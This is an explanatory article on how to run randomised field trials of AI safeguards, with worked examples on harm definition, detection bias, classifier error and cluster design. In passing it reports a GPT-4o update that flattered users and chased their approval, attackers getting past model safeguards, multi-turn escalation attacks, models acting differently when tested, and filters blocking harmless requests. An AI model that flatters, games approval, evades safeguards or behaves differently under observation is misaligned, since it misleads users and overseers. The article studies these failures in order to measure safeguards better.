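# Field trials of AI safeguards: testing whether a deployed safety measure reduces harm

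## What a field trial adds to laboratory tests of a safeguard

A safeguard is a measure added to an AI system, or to the way people use it, to prevent harm. Developers test most safeguards in the laboratory by sending the system a large number of prompts and scoring the replies. In a field trial, the organisers randomly choose which of a product's users get the safeguard, then count how often the harm occurs among those who have it and those who don't. Drug regulators have long asked for trials of this kind before a medicine goes on sale, but AI safeguards usually reach the public without one.

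Several kinds of safeguard are already in everyday use. A content filter is a separate program that screens prompts before they reach the model and replies before they reach the user, and blocks those it classes as dangerous. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study of four chatbots, also describes age checks and the automatic insertion of a crisis line's number when a conversation turns to self-harm. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as sending emails or editing files. Some developers now require the user to confirm an agent's plan before the agent acts, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the November 2025 update to a scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

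### The chain from safeguard to harm

A hypothetical company sells teams of 50 users an AI agent that can delete data and share it with outsiders. The safeguard is an optional confirmation step in which the agent shows the user what it is about to delete or share and waits for approval. The harm outcome, the event the safeguard should prevent, is a confirmed data loss or exposure within 90 days. Without the safeguard, this happens to 4% of users, an average of two per team. These figures are made up.

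The confirmation step prevents a loss only if five things happen in order. Someone has to switch it on, since it is optional. The user has to see the message, which will not happen if a colleague has written a script that approves everything overnight. The user then has to read what the agent proposes and think about it. Next, the user has to act differently as a result, for instance by cancelling the deletion or correcting the list of recipients. Finally, the change has to prevent a loss that would otherwise have occurred, which is not the case if the user cancels the deletion of a folder that has a good backup.

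The middle of this chain is a known weak spot. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people who oversee AI systems often trust them too much, a tendency called automation bias. A user who has approved forty sensible actions in a row may well approve the forty-first without reading it.

Small failure rates at each link also compound. If four in five cases got through each of the five links, the safeguard would avert only about a third of the losses within its reach (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Other safeguards fail at different points. A content filter runs automatically for every user, but a user it blocks can rephrase the request or go to another product. A crisis line helps only if the person contacts it. Anything a tester measures before the last link is an intermediate outcome, which may or may not lead to harm.

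### Where benchmarks and red-teaming stop

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark for a filter might consist of dangerous and innocent prompts, scored by the share that the filter sorts correctly. This score is useful because a filter that cannot tell the two apart will not protect anyone. But the test involves no users, so it does not measure how people respond to the filter.

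Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Their 2026 report cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testing is also difficult because some models now behave differently when a task looks like a test.

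Red-teaming is more flexible. People or an automated system act as an adversary and search for ways around the safeguard. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. That figure measures how well a safeguard resists expert attackers. Estimating harm would also require knowing how many people attack the product and what they do with the output. A red team's failure to find faults is only weak evidence that a safeguard works, since red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have little time or limited access to the system.

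A test may also examine the wrong version of a system. A company may offer the same model through an application programming interface (API), which connects it to other software with few protections, and through a public app, to which the company can add filters and other controls. Steel and colleagues tested both routes, running 420 attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in English and French. The attacks covered six categories of harm from a Canadian online-safety bill. In each attack, one AI model opened with a harmless topic and pressed step by step towards a harmful request, and another model scored the replies.

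ChatGPT produced the harmful content in 62% of attacks through the API and 38% through the app. For Gemini, the figures were 62% and 67%, so its app added essentially no protection. Meta AI had no API to compare with at the time, but its app, which has a filter that stops requests before the model can answer, produced the content in only 5% of attacks.

ChatGPT's 24-point gap may not be due to the app's safeguards alone. The app mostly ran a smaller model than the one Steel and colleagues reached through the API, and sometimes a stronger one. They state that they cannot separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. The audit shows that testing the API can lead to wrong conclusions about the product people use. It does not measure what any one safeguard contributes, and its attacks imitate a determined user who knows some tricks, not someone who simply asks a question.

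### What people did with a model's knowledge

The best evidence on the human links comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a study of medical advice with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it and chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use either one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

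When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. For participants who used the same models, the figures were below 34.5% and below 44.2%. These participants did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

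The transcripts show where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. Of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and users added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the signs of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. More information was lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were barely able to tell which were correct.

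Bean and colleagues tested whether two cheaper methods could have predicted this result. They matched 236 questions from a medical examination benchmark to the scenarios, and found that scores above 80% on the questions sometimes corresponded to success rates below 20% among participants. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted the human results.

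The study has limits as a guide to safeguards. It tested an aid rather than a protective measure, and nobody's health was at stake because the participants were reasoning about a story on a screen. The three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages may not hold for current products. The failure of both substitutes is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the method of testing. A correct, clearly worded warning could fail to get through to the user, just as a correct diagnosis can. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, senior researcher Adam Mahdi calls for testing with diverse, real users and compares it to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass.

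### How much is known about safeguards in use

Very little evidence of that kind exists. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe important gaps in what researchers know about the real-world effectiveness of technical safeguards. They attribute these gaps partly to how quickly companies develop and release models, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. Shared measures of real-world performance are also scarce. The update cites an analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their own risk management. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

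Bengio and colleagues reach much the same assessment in the full report of February 2026, which draws on research published before December 2025. They find limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, and note that missing incident reports and monitoring make it hard to judge how far current practices reduce risk. They add that an effective safeguard does not ensure safety by itself, since developers differ in whether and how they adopt it. The methods they list include field-testing, which they define as evaluating a system's performance and impact in a real operational environment. This definition is broad enough that a company could satisfy it by watching a safeguard in use, without a comparison group.

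### Why watching the harm rate is not enough

Suppose the invented company switches on the confirmation step for every team on 1 April and checks its records. It finds that 4% of users had a confirmed data loss or exposure in the 90 days before the change and 3% in the 90 days after. This before-and-after comparison measures harm to users, which no laboratory test does, but it cannot establish what caused the fall. The company may have updated the agent's model in the same month, or users may have learned which tasks to keep away from the agent. And if a run of bad incidents prompted the company to add the step, the rate would probably have dropped anyway, because an unusually bad quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

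Comparing users who turned the step on with users who left it off is no better, because people who choose an extra check are likely to be careful in other ways too. They may keep backups and read the names on a sharing list, so they would have lost less data even without the step.

The company needs to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same users over the same 90 days without the safeguard. Nobody can observe this directly, but randomisation provides a substitute. If the company assigns the safeguard at random, careful and careless users will tend to fall into both groups in similar proportions, and so will people who differ in ways that nobody recorded. Both groups also experience the same model update and busy season. Any difference in losses then comes from the safeguard or from chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large a difference chance alone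 would plausibly produce.

In this example, it makes more sense to randomly assign whole teams than individual users, because colleagues share folders. If users were assigned individually, one who stopped a mistaken deletion would also protect the other 49 people on the team, including any in the comparison group. A group that enters a trial as a unit is called a cluster. It can be a team, a school class or, as in studies of an AI safety check in Kenyan clinics, all the patients of one clinician. Because members of a team tend to resemble each other, a trial that assigns clusters needs more users, by a factor known as the design effect.

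The company can offer the safeguard to a team, but it cannot make people use it. Uptake is the degree to which people who were offered the safeguard receive it, see it and act on it, and it will rarely be complete. Leaving people who never switched the safeguard on out of the analysis is a mistake. They may be the most hurried users, and removing them from one group while their counterparts stay in the other would make the safeguard look better than it is.

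The usual solution is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcome between everyone assigned the safeguard and everyone not assigned it, whether or not they used it. If 40 in every 1,000 users suffer a loss in the comparison teams and 30 in every 1,000 do in the teams offered an optional confirmation step, the effect is ten fewer losses per 1,000 users. A company deciding whether to sell the agent with this step needs that estimate, because its future customers will sometimes ignore the step too. Measuring how much the step helps people who use it only because it was offered, known as the complier effect, takes a further calculation. An intention-to-treat effect close to zero could mean that the step does nothing for those who use it, or that hardly anyone switched it on.

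## Choosing and measuring the harm

An estimate of an intention-to-treat effect can only be as accurate as the count of the outcome being compared. Suppose that in the running example, 4.0% of users in the comparison teams actually suffer a data loss or exposure within 90 days, against 3.2% in the teams offered the confirmation step. Offering the step therefore prevents harm to one in 125 users. Depending on how the company counts these incidents, its records could show that benefit, a smaller one, or an increase in harm.

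### From a worry to a countable event

A safeguard usually starts from a worry that is too vague to measure, such as "the agent might do something to our files that we regret". The company has to define the harm precisely enough that two independent reviewers would agree on whether a given case qualifies. The definition must state who is harmed, what event counts as harm, what period it covers, who looks for the harm, and what rule they use to judge it.

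The measured harm depends on which victims are counted. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents involving chatbots and similar systems, and counted only harm to the organisation that deployed the system. Almost 90% of that harm was damage to reputation. An insurer might want this figure, but it leaves out a user who followed bad advice and whose case never reached the press. In the running example, an exposure may hurt customers whose addresses were in the file and who have never used the agent. The company can still include them by attributing each exposure to the user whose agent shared the file. It should also count users with at least one event instead of counting events, because a single bad script could delete 200 folders in a night and dominate the total.

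The event measured should be something that happens to a person or their property. Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarises a workshop on measuring chatbot harms, where participants stressed the difference between harmful outcomes, the mechanisms that produce them and the social setting in which they occur. Lists of AI harms often mix these. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles and found 22 types of harm and risk in the conceptual ones. It sorted these into five groups, three of which contain things that happen to users, such as psychosis, emotional dependence or a loss of thinking skills. The other two contain failures of the chatbot, such as false information and flattery, and structural problems, such as weak regulation, either of which may or may not hurt someone.

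Even experts disagree about what counts as harm. When Diel and colleagues decided which articles to include, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, mainly because they were unsure how much harm an article had to describe to qualify. If a trial's outcome were defined with the same uncertainty, its count of harms would reflect its reviewers' opinions.

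The measurement period has to be long enough for the harm to develop. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describe chatbot users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, often across hundreds of exchanges. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, likewise argue that tests of a model alone miss harms that emerge through sustained use. Data losses can also surface late, for example when someone needs a deleted contract at the end of the quarter. The company could count events that occur within 90 days of assignment and allow another 30 days for discovery. The 90 days should start on the day of assignment in both groups, because the comparison group would have no date to match the day a user first switched the step on.

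Someone then has to look equally hard for the harm in both groups and judge each case by a written rule. The company might check every team's folders and sharing lists for changes each night and send suspicious ones to two reviewers who do not know which group a case came from. A third reviewer would settle disagreements. Doctors judged patient notes in a similar way in the studies of an AI safety check in Kenyan clinics. The outcome could be the share of users whose agent, within 90 days of assignment, either deleted data that the team could not restore within one working day or gave an outsider access to a file that its owner had not meant to share. The company should commit to this definition before the trial starts, because afterwards it could easily pick whichever one makes the product look best.

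### What each source of data leaves out

No single source finds every case. Each also has its own flaw that makes it more likely to miss cases in one group than in the other. In a trial, this imbalance matters more than the total number of cases missed.

| Source | What it leaves out | How the safeguard can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Anything that happens outside the product | The safeguard adds log entries or changes what people type |
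| User reports | People who do not notice the harm, or do not bother to report it | The safeguard draws attention to mistakes |
| Surveys | People who do not reply, and events they have forgotten | Users who know they have the safeguard may answer more favourably |
| Follow-up calls | People who do not pick up; high costs keep samples small | A caller who knows the group may ask harder questions |
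| Official records | Harm that never reaches a hospital, court or regulator | A referral to help creates records of its own |
| Blinded expert review | Cases that nobody passes to the experts | Traces of the safeguard in the file reveal the group |

Logs are easy to collect and cover everyone. They suit the data-loss example fairly well, because most of the harm happens inside the product, but they are a poor measure of harm in a person's life. Morrin and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, because two users may write similar things in very different states, and the psychiatric patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. The researchers suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strong their urge to continue is, then following up on sleep and behaviour.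 For severe outcomes, they propose that consenting users donate transcripts and that researchers link these to health records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

User reports are better for identifying harms than for measuring how common they are. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them, many of whom came from a support group. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports from a survey by an organisation called the Human Line Project. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses 575,000 Reddit posts from 1,000 forums over 18 months, but does not claim that they represent wider public concern. Collecting more reports does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how many users they were drawn from or how many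 others suffered the same harm without reporting it. Chung (2026) concludes that formal monitoring will be needed to establish whether the harms in media reports match verifiable clinical risks. A trial at least provides the denominator for a rate, because the company knows how many people it assigned to each group.

Surveys and calls reach people who would never file a report, but they depend on what participants say about themselves. The blog post *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 39 randomised trials of mental-health chatbots, 35 of which had a high risk of bias, mainly because participants can hardly avoid knowing whether they have been talking to a chatbot. Users will also know whether they have a confirmation step, but the company can hide this from the people who make the calls and judge the losses.

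An advantage of official records is that someone outside the company creates them, usually for another purpose. But they can mislead when the safeguard works by getting people help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that alerts a person close to the user in a serious safety situation. If those contacts take users to hospital, admissions could rise in the group with the feature even if fewer people hurt themselves. An organiser who expects this would do better to count injuries than admissions.

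### A real benefit that looks like a harm

Detection bias is a false difference that arises because people notice or report harm more often in one group than in the other. The confirmation step could easily cause it. A user who approved the wrong list of files may later recognise the mistake, while a user in the comparison group may assume that a colleague moved the folder.

Suppose the company relies on user reports, and that users report 50% of harms in the comparison group and 70% in the safeguard group. The records would then show:

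- comparison group: 4.0% × 0.50 = 2.00%
- safeguard group: 3.2% × 0.70 = 2.24%

The step prevents eight losses or exposures per 1,000 users, yet in the records it appears to cause between two and three extra. A larger trial would produce the same wrong answer with more apparent certainty, because the error comes from reporting rather than chance.

The records wrongly show more harm in the safeguard group whenever the gap in reporting is proportionally larger than the gap in harm. Here, users in the safeguard group report 1.4 times as large a share of their harms (0.70/0.50), while the true rate of harm in the comparison group is 1.25 times as high (4.0/3.2). If users in the safeguard group reported 62.5% of their harms, the recorded rates would be equal. Under-reporting distorts the comparison less when it is the same in both groups. If both groups reported 50% of harms, the recorded rates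 would be 2.0% in the comparison group and 1.6% in the safeguard group. The absolute difference would halve, but the relative reduction would still be a fifth.

The best protection is a data source that works the same way in both groups, such as the nightly comparison of folders. A company that has to use reports can audit a random sample of users in each group, find all their losses and calculate what share was reported. Dividing each group's recorded rate by its share estimates the true rate, giving 2.00/0.50 = 4.0 for the comparison group and 2.24/0.70 = 3.2 for the group with the safeguard. These estimates are rough because an audit of 1,000 comparison users would find about 40 harms, which would let the company place the reporting rate only between about 35% and 65%.

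Detection bias can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If a chatbot ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide, some users will learn not to mention it. The logs will then contain fewer signs of distress, whether or not the users feel better.

### Errors made by an automated classifier

Reviewing every case by hand is expensive, so companies often use software to pick out the harmful ones. Two figures describe how well such a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity sounds accurate, and in the running example it would give these counts:

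| Per 1,000 users | Comparison group | Safeguard group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users harmed | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| Harmed users flagged (80%) | 32.0 | 25.6 |
| Unharmed users flagged by mistake (1%) | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| All users flagged | 41.6 | 35.3 |

The measured difference is about 6.3 per 1,000, or 0.63 percentage points, instead of 0.8. False alarms are almost equally common in both groups, so they nearly cancel out in the subtraction, while the missed cases take away part of the real difference. In general, if *p* is the true harm rate, the measured rate is

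sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

The measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which here is 0.80 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.79. The apparent relative reduction also shrinks, from 20% to about 15%. The company would need roughly 70% more users to detect the smaller difference as reliably.

The comparison group's measured rate of 4.16% is very close to the true 4.0%, but only because the false alarms happen to roughly offset the missed cases. A company that checked its classifier by comparing totals would wrongly conclude that it was nearly perfect. The proper check is to have blinded reviewers examine a random sample of both flagged and unflagged users.

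If the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the company can divide the measured difference by 0.79 to get the true difference. That assumption needs testing because the confirmation step adds phrases about deleting and sharing to a user's transcript, which could cause errors in a classifier that reads transcripts. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2% in the safeguard group alone, the classifier would flag 45.0 users per 1,000 there against 41.6 in the comparison group, and the benefit would again look like a harm.

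The rarer the harm, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the classifier in the example would flag 120 real cases and about 1,000 false ones in every 100,000 users, so only about one flag in nine would be right. OpenAI makes the same general point about its own system, though that system's accuracy may be quite different from the example's. It also warns that small differences in method can significantly change the reported numbers for such rare conversations.

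### When an intermediate outcome can stand in for harm

Some harms are too rare or appear too slowly for a trial to count, so organisers measure an earlier step towards the harm instead. In the running example, the company might count users who approve at least one unsafe action. This happens more often than a loss and can be seen immediately, so a smaller and shorter trial would be enough.

An intermediate outcome can mislead because the safeguard may change how often that outcome leads to harm. Suppose 20% of comparison users approve an unsafe action and one in five of them goes on to suffer a loss or exposure, which gives the 4.0%. The confirmation step halves unsafe approvals to 10%. If the same share of those approvals led to harm, the harm rate would fall to 2.0%. But the step may mostly catch obvious mistakes that someone would have corrected anyway, leaving approvals that are more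 dangerous on average. If 32% of the users who still approve an unsafe action suffer harm, the true rate is 3.2%, only a fifth lower than in the comparison group.

A correlation between the two measures across users is therefore weak evidence that one can stand in for the other, and causation may even run the other way. Heavy dependence on chatbots is correlated with anxiety and depression, but Diel and colleagues cite a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that mental-health problems predicted later dependence, while dependence did not predict later mental-health problems. A safeguard that reduced dependence might leave those adolescents just as unwell.

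Several earlier randomised trials that measured both outcomes would provide much better evidence. If the safeguards that reduced unsafe approvals most had also reduced losses most, the company could predict with some confidence how a new one would affect losses. The trials would have to involve similar safeguards, products and users. The organisers would also need good reason to think that the new safeguard doesn't cause harm in some other way, such as by making users careless about backups. Even this evidence may not hold for long. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* notes that general-purpose chatbots change so rapidly that safety findings soon become outdated.

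Sometimes the link between an intermediate outcome and harm is short enough to need little proof. If an agent permanently deletes the only copy of a file that a team needs, the deletion is itself the loss. When the link is longer and there is no trial evidence for it, an intermediate outcome is more useful for ruling a safeguard out than for showing that it works. If the confirmation step does not reduce unsafe approvals at all, it is unlikely to prevent losses, but a reduction in unsafe approvals would not show that it prevents them.

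Almost none of the necessary evidence exists for chatbots and mental health. Of the 29 studies of mental-health support that Diel and colleagues found, 18 scored replies to invented cases or benchmark questions, and only two examined interactions between patients and chatbots. Diel and colleagues point out that a bad reply may hurt a user or the user may ignore it, and conclude that nobody has quantified the harmful impact. Their review deliberately left out benefits and did not grade the quality of the studies, so it cannot show that chatbots do more harm than good. A Virginia legislative commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also finds little scientific evidence for causal claims about whole populations.

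#### OpenAI's update for sensitive conversations

This gap limits what anyone can conclude from one of the most detailed company reports on a safeguard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, with contributions from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI chose as its outcome a reply that did not fully comply with its own written guide to desired behaviour.

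OpenAI estimated that, in real traffic, undesired replies fell by 65% in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% where users showed signs of emotional reliance. Clinicians also compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, on challenging conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies across the three areas. Agreement between pairs of clinicians ranged from 71% to 77%.

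The gains varied more in automated tests. On mental-health conversations, compliance rose from 27% with the previous version to 92%, but on suicide and self-harm it rose only from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose difficult examples for these tests, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

All these figures describe replies, so they give good reason to think that ChatGPT behaved differently, but none of them counts suicide attempts, hospital admissions or people who contacted a helpline. Bean and colleagues' experiment with medical scenarios showed that people can get much less out of a model than its abilities would suggest. The traffic figures also compare different periods. OpenAI was expanding access to crisis lines, sending sensitive conversations to safer models and adding reminders to take breaks over the same months, so even a fall in harm would have been hard to attribute to the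 new model.

#### The sycophancy episode

A randomised trial can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how testing missed the problem. Before release, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users while others kept the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how much they used the product.

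The A/B test results looked good, and so did most results from tests without users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI said that the A/B tests lacked the right signals and that no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy.

The test had little chance of catching the problem, because people often like being agreed with. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so OpenAI was partly testing whether the model had become better at getting the approval it was trained to get. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.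 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at that point. It could have used its A/B system to assign versions at that scale for months, and later asked some users about decisions they regretted or relationships that had suffered.

#### Later company data

Company publications since then have continued to report mainly on replies and procedures. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over several messages. As a useful check for side effects, OpenAI ran internal tests on everyday chats and found that replies were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI aims to complete human review of an alert in under one hour, and acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what the person is experiencing. Fast review is valuable, but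 several more things have to happen after it before an injury is prevented.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. They also ask companies to publish the results of safety experiments whatever the outcome. With such data, researchers could test whether better replies lead to fewer injuries. Even a very large trial may record too few of the rarest injuries to give an answer.

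### Combined outcomes, displaced harm and costs

A composite outcome counts a person as harmed if any one of several events occurs. "Data loss or exposure" is a composite. Combining events raises the count and makes an effect easier to detect, but it can hide changes in how common each event is. Suppose 3.0% of comparison users lose data and 1.0% suffer an exposure, with no overlap. In the safeguard group, losses fall to 2.0% while exposures rise to 1.2%, perhaps because users trust the safeguard to catch wrong recipients and stop checking. The total falls from 4.0% to 3.2%, as before, which hides the rise in exposures. If an exposure is ten times as bad for the company as a loss, the weighted total per 100 users rises from 13 to 14, so the company ends up slightly worse off.

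The events in a composite should be similarly serious, and the organisers should report each type separately. Adding trivial events is particularly risky. If the company included every complaint about a misplaced file, complaints would soon outnumber real losses and determine the result.

A safeguard can also shift harm to places the company doesn't measure. Users who find the confirmation step tiresome may give some jobs to another company's agent that doesn't have one. If 0.5% of users in the safeguard group lost data only through such tools, the company's own logs would show a fall from 4.0% to 2.7%, although the true rate in that group was 3.2%. The trial should therefore count losses through any tool, by asking users or inspecting the shared folders. Content filters raise the same problem, because the first product's logs record a success even when a blocked user turns to another chatbot.

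A safeguard may also change the form of a harm. Many chatbots stop abruptly when a user brings up suicide. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a therapist walking out of the room, and cite research linking premature endings in psychotherapy to poorer outcomes. They do not claim this proves that any chatbot rule is harmful, but it is a reason for researchers testing such a rule to follow up with the people it cuts off, instead of counting each refusal as a harm prevented.

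The burden a safeguard places on users needs to be defined as carefully as the harm. If each user sees five confirmation messages a day and spends six seconds on each, the messages take 30 minutes of that user's time over 60 working days. Since the company has to offer the step to 125 users to spare one of them a loss, sparing that user takes about 62 hours of other people's time. That would be worthwhile if a typical loss wipes out a month of work, but not if it means an afternoon of retyping.

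A filter's main drawback is usually that it blocks some harmless requests. To estimate how many, the company can take a random sample of blocked requests and ask blinded reviewers which ones the written policy allowed. Counting complaints would give too low a figure, because many people rephrase or give up instead of complaining. The harm from a wrongly blocked request can range from a novelist losing some time on a crime scene to a nurse losing a patient because she could not get an answer about an overdose. The company should decide before the trial which of these harms it will count and how large they can be before the safeguard is no longer worth having.

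## Deciding who gets the safeguard: users, teams or whole sites

Once it has defined the harm, the company has to decide what to assign at random. The simplest choice is to assign each user separately. This gives the most precise estimate for a given number of users, but it works only if one user's assignment has no effect on another user's harm. That condition fails in the running example because users share folders, and people who use AI products also share accounts, scripts and advice. Assigning larger groups keeps most of these connections within one arm of the trial, but makes the estimate less precise.

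### How one user's safeguard affects another

Interference occurs when one person's assignment changes another person's outcome. Contamination is the narrower case in which people in the comparison group receive the safeguard or are influenced by it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which offers 33 guidelines for trials of how access to AI affects people, lists both as threats. In one of its examples, employees in the comparison group hear about an AI tool from colleagues and start using it. In another, they receive templates that a colleague made with the tool.

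The benefit of the confirmation step could spread in much the same way. Suppose the step shows a user that her agent is about to send a file to a former client. She deletes the old address from the team's contact list, so her colleagues' agents can't make the same mistake. She may also warn her colleagues. Both actions make the comparison group safer, so the step looks less useful than it is. If a quarter of the benefit reached comparison users, their harm rate would fall from 4.0% to 3.8%, and the measured difference would be 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.8.

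Interference can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. A user who finds the confirmation messages tiresome may hand risky jobs to a colleague whose agent does not ask for confirmation. Suppose the two groups are the same size and jobs that cause a tenth of the safeguard group's losses move to the comparison group in this way. The rate would drop from 4% to 3.6% in the safeguard group and rise from 4% to 4.4% in the comparison group, so the safeguard would appear to cut losses by 18% even if it prevented none.

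Shared accounts make the groups with and without the safeguard less distinct. If a couple shares one chatbot subscription and the company assigns a filter by device, either of them can retry a blocked request on the other device, which may not have the filter.

An agent in one group may also affect the other group through someone outside the trial. Suppose a supplier shares a folder with two teams, and only one team has the confirmation step. If the other team's agent overwrites a price list, the supplier may restrict access for everyone, which would also prevent a later accident by the agent with the safeguard. Assigning each team separately would not remove this link, so the company would have to assign all the teams that work with that supplier to the same group.

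### What it costs to assign groups

Colleagues do similar work, share habits and often make the same mistakes, so a second user from a team adds less information than a user from elsewhere. The intracluster correlation, ρ (rho), measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters, such as teams, rather than within them. It ranges from 0, where colleagues are no more alike than strangers, to 1, where everyone in a team has the same outcome.

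Even a small ρ can matter. When a harm affects 4% of users, its total variance is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. If ρ is 0.02, then 2% of that variance, or about 0.00077, lies between teams. The square root of 0.00077 is 0.028, so teams' underlying harm rates have a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points around the 4% average.

The cost in precision follows from the variance of a team's average. Let each user's outcome have variance σ², and let any two members of a team of *m* people have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *m*². There are *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ², which gives

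[*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²] / *m*² = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

For *m* unrelated users, the variance would be σ²/*m*. The extra factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Averaging over many teams divides both variances by the same number, so the factor doesn't change. The number of users a trial needs is proportional to the variance, so the company can calculate the number for individual assignment and multiply it by the design effect. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) credits this method to Donner, Birkett and Buck.

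For teams of 50 with ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. A trial that assigns teams needs almost twice as many users as one that assigns users individually, and a team of 50 provides about as much information as 25 unrelated people. An analyst who treated all users as independent would get confidence intervals about 30% too narrow. If the safeguard had no effect, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 16% of the time.

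Making the teams larger helps little. As a team grows, the information it provides approaches that of 1/ρ independent users, which here is 50. A team of 500 provides about as much information as 46 independent users. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, therefore advise adding clusters rather than enlarging them where there is a choice.

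Real teams also differ in size, which raises the cost further. The usual measure of this is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of team size divided by the mean. Rutterford and colleagues give a design effect that uses it, where *m* is now the mean size:

1 + [(CV² + 1)*m* − 1]ρ.

With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 40, the CV is 0.8 and the design effect is 1 + (1.64 × 50 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.62. This is cautious because the formula overestimates the sample needed for most analyses of individual-level data. A CV of 0.8 is also fairly high. *Cluster randomized trials utilizing primary care electronic health records* describes two trials that used general practice records, with CVs of 0.53 and 0.56. With a CV of 0.55, the design effect in the example would be 2.28.

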